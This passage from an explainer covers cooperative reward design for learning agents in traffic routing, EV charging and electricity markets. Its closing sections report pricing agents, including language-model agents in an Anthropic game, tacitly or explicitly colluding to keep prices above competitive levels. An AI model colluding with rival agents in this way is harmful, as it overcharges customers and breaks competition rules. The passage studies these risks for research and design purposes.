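| Total travel time in seconds | Own time only | Plus delay to automated vehicles | Plus delay to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
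| All vehicles | 27,494 | 27,495 | 27,489 |
| Automated vehicles | 1,855 | 1,851 | 1,848 |
| Automated vehicles with shorter trips than under the selfish reward | – | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Total travel time for all vehicles fell by at most 5 seconds, or about 0.02%, while the selfish runs had a standard deviation of 16 seconds. Most of the automated vehicles' gain came from one vehicle, whose trip became 7 seconds shorter. A large effect was unlikely with only ten learning vehicles and a short training period, so the Saint-Arnoult results provide little evidence for or against the reward.

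### Ingolstadt with 40% automated vehicles

The October 2026 follow-up, *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (Psarou, Rams and colleagues), is a better test. It simulated 1,035 vehicles in Ingolstadt and 523 in Provins, each with four possible routes. Human drivers learned for 300 days. Automated vehicles then replaced some of them and trained for 10,000 days as independent learners using REINFORCE. The reward now included the full delay instead of a compressed version.

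When 40% of vehicles in Ingolstadt were automated and had selfish rewards, average travel time fell by 3.7% for the automated vehicles but rose by 1.7% for the human drivers, who were the majority. Across all vehicles, it fell by 0.5%. With a social weight of 0.1, travel time rose by only 1.1% for human drivers and fell by 0.9% overall.

Psarou and colleagues emphasise that the automated vehicles also saved more time with the social term, 3.79% compared with 3.74%. But there were only three runs, and the standard deviation between them was about 0.7 points, so it is safer to conclude that the term, at this small weight, did not noticeably reduce their time saving.

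A weight of 0.2 helped human drivers by another 0.1 percentage points. But it cut the automated vehicles' saving by 1.3 points, and the overall reduction fell to about 0.4%, slightly less than with selfish vehicles. Performance was even worse at 0.5. In Provins, performance didn't decline until the weight reached 1.

Overshooting, as in Pigou's example at $\beta = 2$, cannot explain a decline that begins at $\beta = 0.2$. At $\beta = 1$, each vehicle receives a full difference reward, so any route change that raises its reward lowers the city's total travel time by the same amount. Since the human drivers' routes are fixed, raising $\beta$ towards 1 should bring each vehicle's goal closer to reducing that total.

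The vehicles probably failed to learn the better routes, even though the reward favoured those routes. A vehicle's own travel time is a single number, but the delay it causes is a sum over 1,034 other vehicles, and small changes at junctions and traffic lights can add noise to each vehicle's delay. If this noise has a standard deviation of 1 second per vehicle and is independent between vehicles, the sum has a standard deviation of 32 seconds. A weight of 0.1 on the sum adds noise of about 3 seconds to the reward, and a weight of 0.5 adds 16. The selfish vehicles' whole gain is only about 22 seconds on a ten-minute trip, so a larger weight may make it harder for a vehicle to learn from its own travel time. The vehicles could also have settled into a poor equilibrium, where no single change of route helps but several changes together would. Longer training or repeated measurements of each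 delay would help distinguish these explanations.

### When only some vehicles count the delay

Suppose 40% of the vehicles on Pigou's roads use the full social weight and the rest are selfish. The selfish 60% all choose the narrow road, where the trip then takes 36 minutes. The socially aware vehicles stay on the wide road, where it takes an hour. The average trip is 45.6 minutes, nearly the optimum, but the selfish vehicles receive the entire saving.

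The Ingolstadt study contains a similar comparison. To save computing time, Psarou and colleagues gave the social term only to the automated vehicles whose route choice affected total travel time most. The table shows changes in travel time from the period before automation, so negative numbers are improvements. All rows with the social term give it a weight of 0.1.

| Automated vehicles with the social term | Human drivers | Automated, with the term | Automated, without it | All vehicles |
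|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.66% | – | −3.74% | −0.50% |
| All | +1.06% | −3.79% | – | −0.88% |
| The 40% with the most impact | +1.25% | −3.30% | −4.10% | −0.76% |
| The 10% with the most impact | +1.50% | +0.18% | −4.21% | −0.61% |
| A random 10% | +1.60% | −3.45% | −3.78% | −0.54% |

Giving the term to 40% of the automated vehicles preserved about two thirds of the benefit to human drivers. It also reduced the extra simulation runs from 4.1 million to about 2.5 million, including those needed to find these vehicles.

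Vehicles with the term in their reward did worse than the other automated vehicles. When only the 10% with the most impact had it, their trips became slightly longer than before automation, while the other automated vehicles saved 4.2%. Part of this gap may not be due to the reward, because vehicles with a large impact may have had less to gain anyway. Giving the term to a random 10% avoids this problem. Those vehicles' disadvantage was only about 0.3 points, which is small compared with the variation between runs.

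Partial adoption can also leave everyone no better off and some much worse off. Suppose half the vehicles are socially aware and there are three roads:

- A bridge open to all vehicles takes 1 hour when half of them use it, and its travel time is proportional to its traffic.
- A main road open only to the selfish vehicles always takes 1 hour.
- A detour open only to the socially aware vehicles always takes just under 2 hours.

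If all vehicles behaved selfishly, those without access to the main road would use the bridge, the others would use the main road, and every trip would take 1 hour. But a socially aware vehicle counts both its own hour on the bridge and the hour of delay it would cause others, so it chooses the detour, which takes nearly 2 hours. Selfish vehicles then switch from the main road to the bridge until the bridge again takes an hour. Their trips still take an hour, and the average across all vehicles rises to almost 1.5 hours.

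Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, proves that when only some drivers are altruistic, total delay can be up to 1.5 times what it would be if all drivers were selfish. This bound applies to linear delays in networks built by joining roads end to end or side by side. The risk is greatest when exactly half the traffic is altruistic. The factor of 1.5 is larger than the 4/3 by which selfishness can multiply the optimal delay.

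The example depends on the vehicles having access to different roads. If the socially aware ones could use the main road, they would take it instead of the detour. Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, prove that in networks of the same type, adding socially aware vehicles never increases total travel time if all vehicles can use all routes and the available routes rule out Braess's paradox. In the simplest linear games, where each driver uses just one road, *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (2011) shows that the worst-case loss shrinks steadily as the fully altruistic share $a$ grows:

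$$\frac{\text{equilibrium total}}{\text{optimal total}} \le \frac{4-2a}{3-a}$$

The limit is 4/3 when no drivers are altruistic, 1.2 when half are, and 1 when all are. A city could therefore reduce the risk by opening the same roads to automated and human-driven vehicles, though people would still start and finish their trips in different places.

### Whether owners would accept the reward

An owner who buys a socially aware car for Pigou's roads could save time by switching it back to selfish routing, with a saving of 24 minutes if 40% of cars are socially aware. Only an owner who cares about other drivers, or has to pay for delaying them, has a reason not to switch. The Ingolstadt figures suggest that the sacrifice could be small with a low weight and wide adoption, but the table compares groups of vehicles and does not show what one owner would gain by switching alone.

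A company that runs a large fleet has a partial incentive to use the social term, because it bears the delays its vehicles cause each other but not the delays they cause human drivers. In Saint-Arnoult, the reward that counted only delays to automated vehicles did not reduce total travel time.

A real toll would give selfish owners a reason to behave as if they had the social term. But Brown points out that the guarantee of reaching the optimum assumes all drivers put the same monetary value on their time. If some ignore the toll, the results can be as bad as with partial altruism. In 2025, Hoffmann, Bujak and colleagues proposed another option, in which automated vehicles that comply with a central plan take turns. On Pigou's roads, a car that alternated between the two would average 45 minutes. Its owner could still save 30 minutes by taking the other road on a day assigned to the wide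 one, so the scheme needs enforcement.

### What the simulations leave out

Human drivers in both studies by Psarou and colleagues stop learning once the automated vehicles arrive. Real drivers would switch to emptier roads, which could undo part of the benefit, and in the three-road example undoes all of it. The simulations also keep the number of trips and the departure times fixed, although faster roads tend to attract more traffic. Training takes 10,000 days, or about 27 years of commuting, so vehicles would have to learn in a simulator and then handle a city that differs from it.

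Vehicles with similar software may also react alike. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), AI agents repeatedly chose between roads after receiving the same traffic message. When the message changed from plain figures to advice that included a warning, no agent took the recommended road in the next round, and the average trip took 100 minutes. Trips still averaged 91 to 96 minutes in later rounds, compared with about 70 to 74 in runs that used plain figures throughout. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024) found that the routes suggested by commercial navigation services already overlapped by 68% to 97%. In its simulated cities, the services helped when few drivers used them, but the benefit shrank or disappeared as more drivers did.

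The closest field evidence comes from a change to ordinary Google Maps route recommendations, which involved no learning vehicles. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes a six-month experiment in ten US cities. In each city, the researchers chose about 100 congested road segments and made the routing software penalize routes that used them, as if the segments had a toll, though drivers were charged nothing. Drivers who would have used these segments got alternatives with similar travel times. The researchers applied the penalty on some days but not others and compared the results.

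Fewer than 2% of trips received a different recommendation. Speeds rose by about 2% on the chosen segments and by 0.35% (0.5% at peak times) across all affected roads, including those that took the extra traffic. These gains are modest, but they occurred on real roads and also benefited drivers who did not use the app.

The averages describe roads, so they do not measure how much time the rerouted drivers gained or lost. Because the change was in effect on some days and not others, drivers also had little chance to notice the faster roads and return to them. A permanent change could therefore have a smaller effect.

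People generally follow the app's suggestion, so Google did not have to persuade them to take a less selfish route. Some objected when they found out. Smith (2026), in *Google Maps Sent Drivers the Long Way on Purpose, Without Their Consent*, criticised the company for not asking first. Drivers can ignore a suggestion they dislike, but a passenger in an automated car may not know which reward its routing software was trained on.

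## Sharing a power grid and bidding in electricity markets

Electricity users can crowd into the hours when power is cheap, just as drivers crowd onto a fast road. Suppose 30 homes on one street each have an electric car that needs two hours of charging at 7 kilowatts (kW), and their supplier offers a low price for six hours every night. If every car starts charging when the low price begins, the chargers together draw 210 kW for two hours and nothing for the next four. If ten cars charged at a time, the chargers would draw 70 kW throughout the six hours, and every owner would still pay the low price.

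The new peak arises without any social dilemma, because all six hours cost the same and nobody on this street has a selfish reason to refuse such a timetable. The peak forms because the price does not depend on how many chargers are running, which leaves them no incentive to avoid each other.

### A new peak at one in the morning

*Herding from Uncoordinated Smart Charging of EVs* (Samende, Akshaya and colleagues, 2025) looked for this effect in data from 96 British homes with electric cars. A company's software scheduled each car to charge when its owner's tariff was lowest, typically between 23:30 and 05:30. The researchers used the recorded charging to simulate two local networks, with 120 and 205 homes, and varied the share of homes with an electric car.

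At a share of about 20%, a new peak appeared at around 01:00. Between 20% and 30% it was about as high as the traditional evening peak, and beyond 30% it was higher, up to four times as high. The cars' location on the network made almost no difference, so the cause was their shared timing. The charging was real, but the overloads were simulated because the 96 homes did not share a network. The software followed a tariff and did not learn by trial and error, but a learning controller rewarded only for a low bill would have the same reason to choose those hours.

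British law already requires charge points to spread out their demand. Under *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021*, a charge point must by default wait a random time of up to ten minutes before it starts charging or changes its rate, though the owner can cancel the delay. It must also be capable of delays of up to 30 minutes. On the example street, the default delay would make the load climb to 210 kW over ten minutes instead of all at once. This protects the grid from a sudden jump, but the load would still peak at 210 kW because each car charges for two hours. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *First Phase Regulations of relevant Energy Smart Appliances* (2025) sets out plans for minimum grid-stability requirements for other smart appliances.

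Samende and colleagues propose paying the companies that schedule car charging. The network operator would give each company a capacity allowance and pay it a fixed fee for every unit of electricity its customers use within that allowance. A company that exceeded the allowance could lose part of its payment, and one that spread its customers' charging more evenly would earn extra. Each company can respond to these incentives because it controls many cars and can arrange for them to take turns charging. The paper does not measure how much the scheme lowers peak demand.

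### When somebody has to take the worse hour

Spreading demand becomes a dilemma when users care when they use electricity. *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (Perera, de Nijs and Garcia, 2026) gives an example with two consumers. Each runs an appliance that draws 5 kW for ten hours, and both prefer to start at the same time. Electricity costs $5 per kilowatt-hour (kWh) while total demand is at most 5 kW, and $10 for every kWh when demand is higher. Each hour of delay costs a consumer $30 in inconvenience, so the ten-hour delay needed to avoid any overlap costs $300. The table gives each consumer's daily cost, so lower numbers are better.

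| | Partner keeps the preferred time | Partner moves |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer keeps the preferred time | $500, $500 | $250, $550 |
| Consumer moves | $550, $250 | $800, $800 |

Keeping the preferred time is cheaper for each consumer whatever the other does, so two selfish consumers pay a total of $1,000 a day. If one moved to another time, the total would fall to $800, but the one that moved would be $50 worse off. If they took turns moving, each would pay an average of $400 a day.

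This game differs from the charging robots' game because the worst outcome is for both to move. Cooperating means doing different things on the same day. A sharing weight only partly solves the problem. With a weight above 1/6 on the partner's cost, moving becomes the better reply to a partner that stays, and the game becomes a version of Chicken. The two consumers then avoid making the same choice, but one of them may end up moving every day.

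Perera and colleagues reduce the game to a single number, $p$. They set the cost of a clash at 1 for each consumer, the cost of having the preferred time alone at 0, and the cost of moving alone at $1+p$. The dollar example has $p = 0.2$. A consumer that moves on the first day and then alternates does better than one that clashes for ever if

$$\frac{1+p}{1-\gamma^2} < \frac{1}{1-\gamma}, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p < \gamma$$

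Two consumers who each copy the other's last action will alternate in this way if one starts by moving and the other does not. If both start at the preferred time, they clash forever. Perera and colleagues simulated two populations in which cheaper strategies became more common, using 1,000 random starting points and $p = 0.5$. Most runs ended in permanent clashes at $\gamma = 0.51$, but more of them ended in turn-taking at $\gamma = 0.95$.

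To favour turn-taking among less patient agents, the researchers added a bonus to the training reward:

$$I = \Omega\,\frac{K}{C}$$

Here $C$ is the agent's cost over an episode, $K$ is how much it could have saved by always choosing its cheapest option, and $\Omega$ is a large constant. An agent receives the bonus only if it gave up some savings, its own cost is below its recent average, and costs for everyone else are also below average. It can check these conditions from total demand and the price, without knowing who the other users are or what they prefer.

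With the bonus, the simulated populations learned to take turns at $\gamma = 0.51$ as well, which cut costs by about 25%. Two reinforcement learners that scheduled one appliance each also learned to alternate. When each had two appliances, they found the better of two equilibria more often with the bonus. In the trial with one appliance each, the training reward weighted the bonus at 99% and the actual bill at 1%, so the method relies on the three conditions to keep the agent's goal close to its owner's.

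### The first homes to adopt the agents

Few people will buy such an agent if it makes them pay for their neighbours' savings. Perera and colleagues paired a population that used the bonus with one that did not, and report that both paid less than when neither population used it. However, the population without the bonus gained more when agents were impatient, which is a form of free-riding.

The cost formulas show how uneven this can be. If the adopter moves first and the two then alternate, their average discounted costs per day are

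$$\text{adopter: } \frac{1+p}{1+\gamma}, \qquad \text{non-adopter: } \frac{\gamma(1+p)}{1+\gamma}$$

At $p = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.95$, the adopter pays 0.77 and the non-adopter 0.73, compared with 1 each if they clash. At $\gamma = 0.51$, the adopter pays 0.99 and the non-adopter 0.51, so the non-adopter gets nearly all of the saving. At $\gamma = 0.3$, an adopter that always moved first would pay 1.15, more than if it had never tried to cooperate. The claim that adopters lose nothing therefore holds only if users are patient or the adopter has a fair chance of going second.

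A partner that refuses to take its turn does little damage. An adopter that copies its partner's last action moves once, loses $p$ on that one day, and goes back to its preferred time when the partner does not move in return.

The "human" users in this model are simulated and follow the ordinary costs, and the analysis covers two users at a time. On a street of 30 homes, one adopter would hardly change the price, so it would be harder to tell whether others were cooperating. Perera and colleagues also note that the number of possible schedules grows exponentially with the number of appliances.

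Asking users to cooperate may achieve little if their rewards stay the same. In *LLM-Mediated Demand Response Coordination in Smart Microgrids*, de Curtò and de Zarzà (2026) simulated 30 households deciding whether to cut their consumption in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Structured messages written by a language model raised the share that cut consumption from 28.0% to 33.3%. With free-form messages, the share was 27.0%.

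### A bonus for a healthy market

Many buildings now have solar panels and batteries, so they can sell electricity as well as use it. Salazar-Peña, Tabares and González-Mancera (2026), in *MARLEM*, argue that agents rewarded only for profit in a local energy market may hold back supply, destabilise prices or ignore the limits of the power lines. Their remedy, which they test in *Harnessing Implicit Cooperation* (2026), scales each agent's reward by the state of the whole market:

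$$R_i = B_i\,(1 + f\,k_i) - g_i - d_i$$

The base reward $B_i$ mainly reflects the agent's own results, with some credit for helping to balance the grid. The factor $f$ measures market health, including congestion and the balance of supply and demand, and $k_i$ measures the agent's contribution to market health. The penalty $g_i$ applies when the agent trades with the outside grid instead of its neighbours, and $d_i$ applies when it leaves demand unmet. Every agent also observes the market-wide measures, so it can learn how its actions relate to them without seeing other agents' private data.

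With $B_i = 10$ and $k_i = 0.5$, an agent's reward before penalties is 14 if $f = 0.8$ and 11 if $f = 0.2$. Because the bonus depends on $k_i$ multiplied by $f$, an idle agent ($k_i = 0$) receives no bonus. The same contribution also earns less when the market is in trouble, which is when help matters most. The penalty for using the outside grid has the opposite effect, since it grows with the imbalance.

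The researchers compared three learning algorithms under three kinds of training: one controller for all agents, separate agents with a shared evaluator during training, and fully separate agents. The best fully separate version used APPO, a variant of PPO that collects experience in parallel. Its coordination score, which measures how closely buying and selling match, was 91.7% of the central controller's. Its grid balance varied 31% less than with a shared evaluator, but it relied more on imports from the outside grid. Another algorithm, SAC, did well with the shared evaluator but failed with fully separate training. The researchers attribute this failure to instability caused by SAC's reward for varied actions. The nine combinations differ in algorithm and training but not in reward, so they don't isolate the bonus's contribution.

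### A shared limit on total demand

In the design of Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026), in *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus*, each building simply tries to lower its own bill, but all of them together must keep their average grid use below a limit $c$. A building that uses $e_i$ units at price $p_t$ has the training reward

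$$u_i = -(p_t + \lambda_i)\,e_i$$

The extra charge $\lambda_i$ works like the toll built into a car's reward, in that it affects behaviour although nobody pays it. Each of the $N$ buildings adjusts its charge as it goes along:

$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \max\{0,\ \lambda_i + \alpha\,(e_i - c/N)\}$$

The charge rises when a building uses more than an equal share of the limit and falls when it uses less. Each building then moves its charge slightly towards the average of its neighbours' charges. A second charge, which buildings do not share, makes sure they eventually meet any demand they postpone. The policy takes the charges as inputs, so the researchers could train it once on many possible values and let the buildings find the right ones later.

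The exchange between neighbours was essential. In the main test, two of seven buildings had twice the demand of the others. Each made up 22% of the total demand, but an equal share of the limit was only 14%. Without the exchange, their charges rose to the maximum, and the group stayed below the limit only by postponing demand indefinitely. With it, the smaller buildings' unused shares offset the larger ones' higher demand, and the group met both the limit and its demand.

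Fixing the charges in advance was no substitute. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues trained agents with 414 different pairs of fixed charges, and only 7 pairs kept the group within the limit without a growing backlog. The exchange also didn't help when the limit was too low to achieve. At a limit of 20% of peak demand, the backlog grew whatever the buildings did, whereas a limit of 27% was achievable.

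The group's costs were 0.086% higher than with a central controller that set one charge for everyone. The central controller used the same trained policies and differed only in how it set the charge, so the 0.086% measures the added cost of communicating locally, not how far costs were from those of the best possible schedule. It therefore isn't comparable to the 91.7% from the local energy market.

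The design scaled to 1,000 buildings, partly because it assumes that one building's actions affect another's situation only through the limit. The limit applies to average use, so it permits temporary spikes. It would allow 30 identical chargers to start at the same moment, as long as they drew little power at other times. Because nobody pays $\lambda_i$, an owner could lower its bill by setting $\lambda_i$ to zero and leaving the others to keep within the limit.

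### How sellers learn to keep prices high

Power plants on the same grid usually sell their electricity through an auction held at least once a day. Each plant's owner submits a bid, the grid operator accepts the cheapest bids that can meet demand, and every accepted plant at a given location receives the same price. An owner who bids higher may raise this price but may also lose sales to a cheaper rival.

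Suppose two owners face the charging robots' payoffs, with a high bid replacing a short charge. An agent that undercuts once while exploring earns 4 instead of 3. If the other agent has learned to answer low bids with low bids, the first then earns 1 per round for several rounds, and its estimate of the value of undercutting falls. The agents can therefore learn to keep bids high without being instructed to collude. Because the next auction is only a day away, the discount factor will be close to 1, well above the robots' threshold of 1/3.

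In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, a 2020 experiment in a general market unrelated to electricity, Emilio Calvano and colleagues tested whether pricing algorithms would learn to collude. The algorithms had no prior knowledge of the market and learned by trial and error. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, quote the main finding, that the algorithms "consistently learn to charge supracompetitive prices, without communicating with one another".

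Seredyński and Tsaousoglou studied the same question in an electricity market. Four generators sold power on a network with seven locations, and each agent saw its own sales and profit and the price at every location. They trained the agents for 100,000 auctions in each of 18 settings, which combined three levels of demand, three degrees of difference between the generators' costs, and power lines with or without limits.

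Prices were modestly above the competitive level without line limits and much higher with them. This pattern alone is not enough to show collusion. The four generators could together produce 157 megawatts (MW), and demand was at most 96 MW, so without line limits any three of them could meet demand. When lines are full, a town may depend on the one plant that can still reach it, and that plant can charge more without its rivals' help.

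### Three tests beyond high profit

To tell collusion from this kind of market power, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou chose the three settings that looked most suspicious and ran three tests on each:

1. They forced one generator to undercut the others for a while. Colluding rivals should lower their bids until it loses money by this, then raise them again.
2. They retrained the agents with very little memory and almost no concern for future profit. Collusion depends on both, so bids should fall.
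3. They let each generator in turn switch to its most profitable bid. Under collusion, the first ones to switch should gain, and profits should then fall below their earlier level as the others respond.

| Setting, all with line limits | Rivals punish undercutting | Without memory and patience | When generators keep undercutting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low demand, large cost differences | Yes | Punishment disappears | Profits mostly end lower |
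| Low demand, medium cost differences | Two of three rivals do | Punishment disappears | Profits end lower for all |
| Medium demand, large cost differences | No | Little change | No consistent fall |

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou conclude that behaviour in both low-demand settings is consistent with tacit collusion, while the high prices in the third setting come from market power alone. Looking only at profits would not have revealed this difference.

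The second test's result is less clear than the table suggests. The test predicted that bids would fall in the low-demand settings, but they did not fall consistently, even though punishment disappeared. Agents that had no memory of undercutting and gave no weight to future profit still bid high. The agents had learned to punish, but it is doubtful how much of the high price depended on punishment. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou accept that market power supported part of the high price.

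### Whether this would happen in real markets

The simulated market was unusually easy to learn. Demand, costs and power lines stayed the same for all 100,000 auctions, equivalent to more than eleven years of hourly auctions. In a real market, weather and plant failures also move prices, so an agent would find it harder to recognise when a rival was undercutting it. During training, each agent's evaluator also used joint information about the market that competing firms would not share, so the agents did not learn completely independently, although they bid separately afterwards. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou call their results an alarm bell and not conclusive evidence.

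Language models weaken the objection that collusion takes too long to learn. In Anthropic's pricing game from August 2026, three to eight agents sold the same product, which each bought for 10. Each agent was supposed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, one pointed out in the first round that a price war would only destroy everyone's margin, and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. Competition law prohibits explicit agreements of this kind between firms.

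Anthropic then removed all direct communication. The agents still matched each other's prices to the penny, using a public board that listed everyone's offers. Matching alone doesn't prove collusion, since fierce competition between sellers with equal costs also leads to equal prices, just above cost. Anthropic classes the behaviour as collusion, and the distinction depends on how far the prices were above 10. The agents were also similar, which makes it easier for each to anticipate the others. Rival firms might use different models, though they might equally buy the same one.

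Removing private communication channels does not fully prevent sellers from colluding, because the public information that helps households avoid hours of high demand also helps sellers notice when a rival has cut its price.

### Whose payoffs the total includes

A designer who wants agents to cooperate has to decide whose gains and losses count. The example with two consumers shows how much this choice matters. Suppose the two prices, $5 and $10 per kWh, are the true production costs of two power plants. The figures below are daily totals.

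| | Both at the preferred time | Taking turns |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers' electricity bills | $1,000 | $500 |
| Consumers' inconvenience | $0 | $300 |
| Production costs | $750 | $500 |
| Profit of the cheaper plant | $250 | $0 |

Taking turns saves the consumers $200 but costs the owner of the cheaper plant $250. When the total includes the owner as well as the consumers, the clash is better by $50, because it avoids $300 of inconvenience and adds only $250 to production costs. If the inconvenience were below $25 an hour, taking turns would be better whether or not the total included the owner.

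A shared reward can do more harm among sellers. Rewarding each generator for the total profit of all generators removes its reason to undercut the others, and that total leaves out the customers who pay the higher prices. Including customers in the total doesn't necessarily help. In Seredyński and Tsaousoglou's market, customers buy the same amount at any price, so as long as the same plants run, a higher price only moves money from customers to generators and the total stays the same. To discourage high prices, the designer would have to give customers' losses extra weight or limit prices directly.

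The market-health bonus of Salazar-Peña and colleagues draws on measures of economic efficiency, including "social welfare", which is the sum of price times quantity over all trades. Despite its name, this measure would double if agents traded the same electricity at twice the price, although nobody would receive anything more useful. Subtracting production costs from what the electricity is worth to its buyers would give a measure that does not rise with the price.
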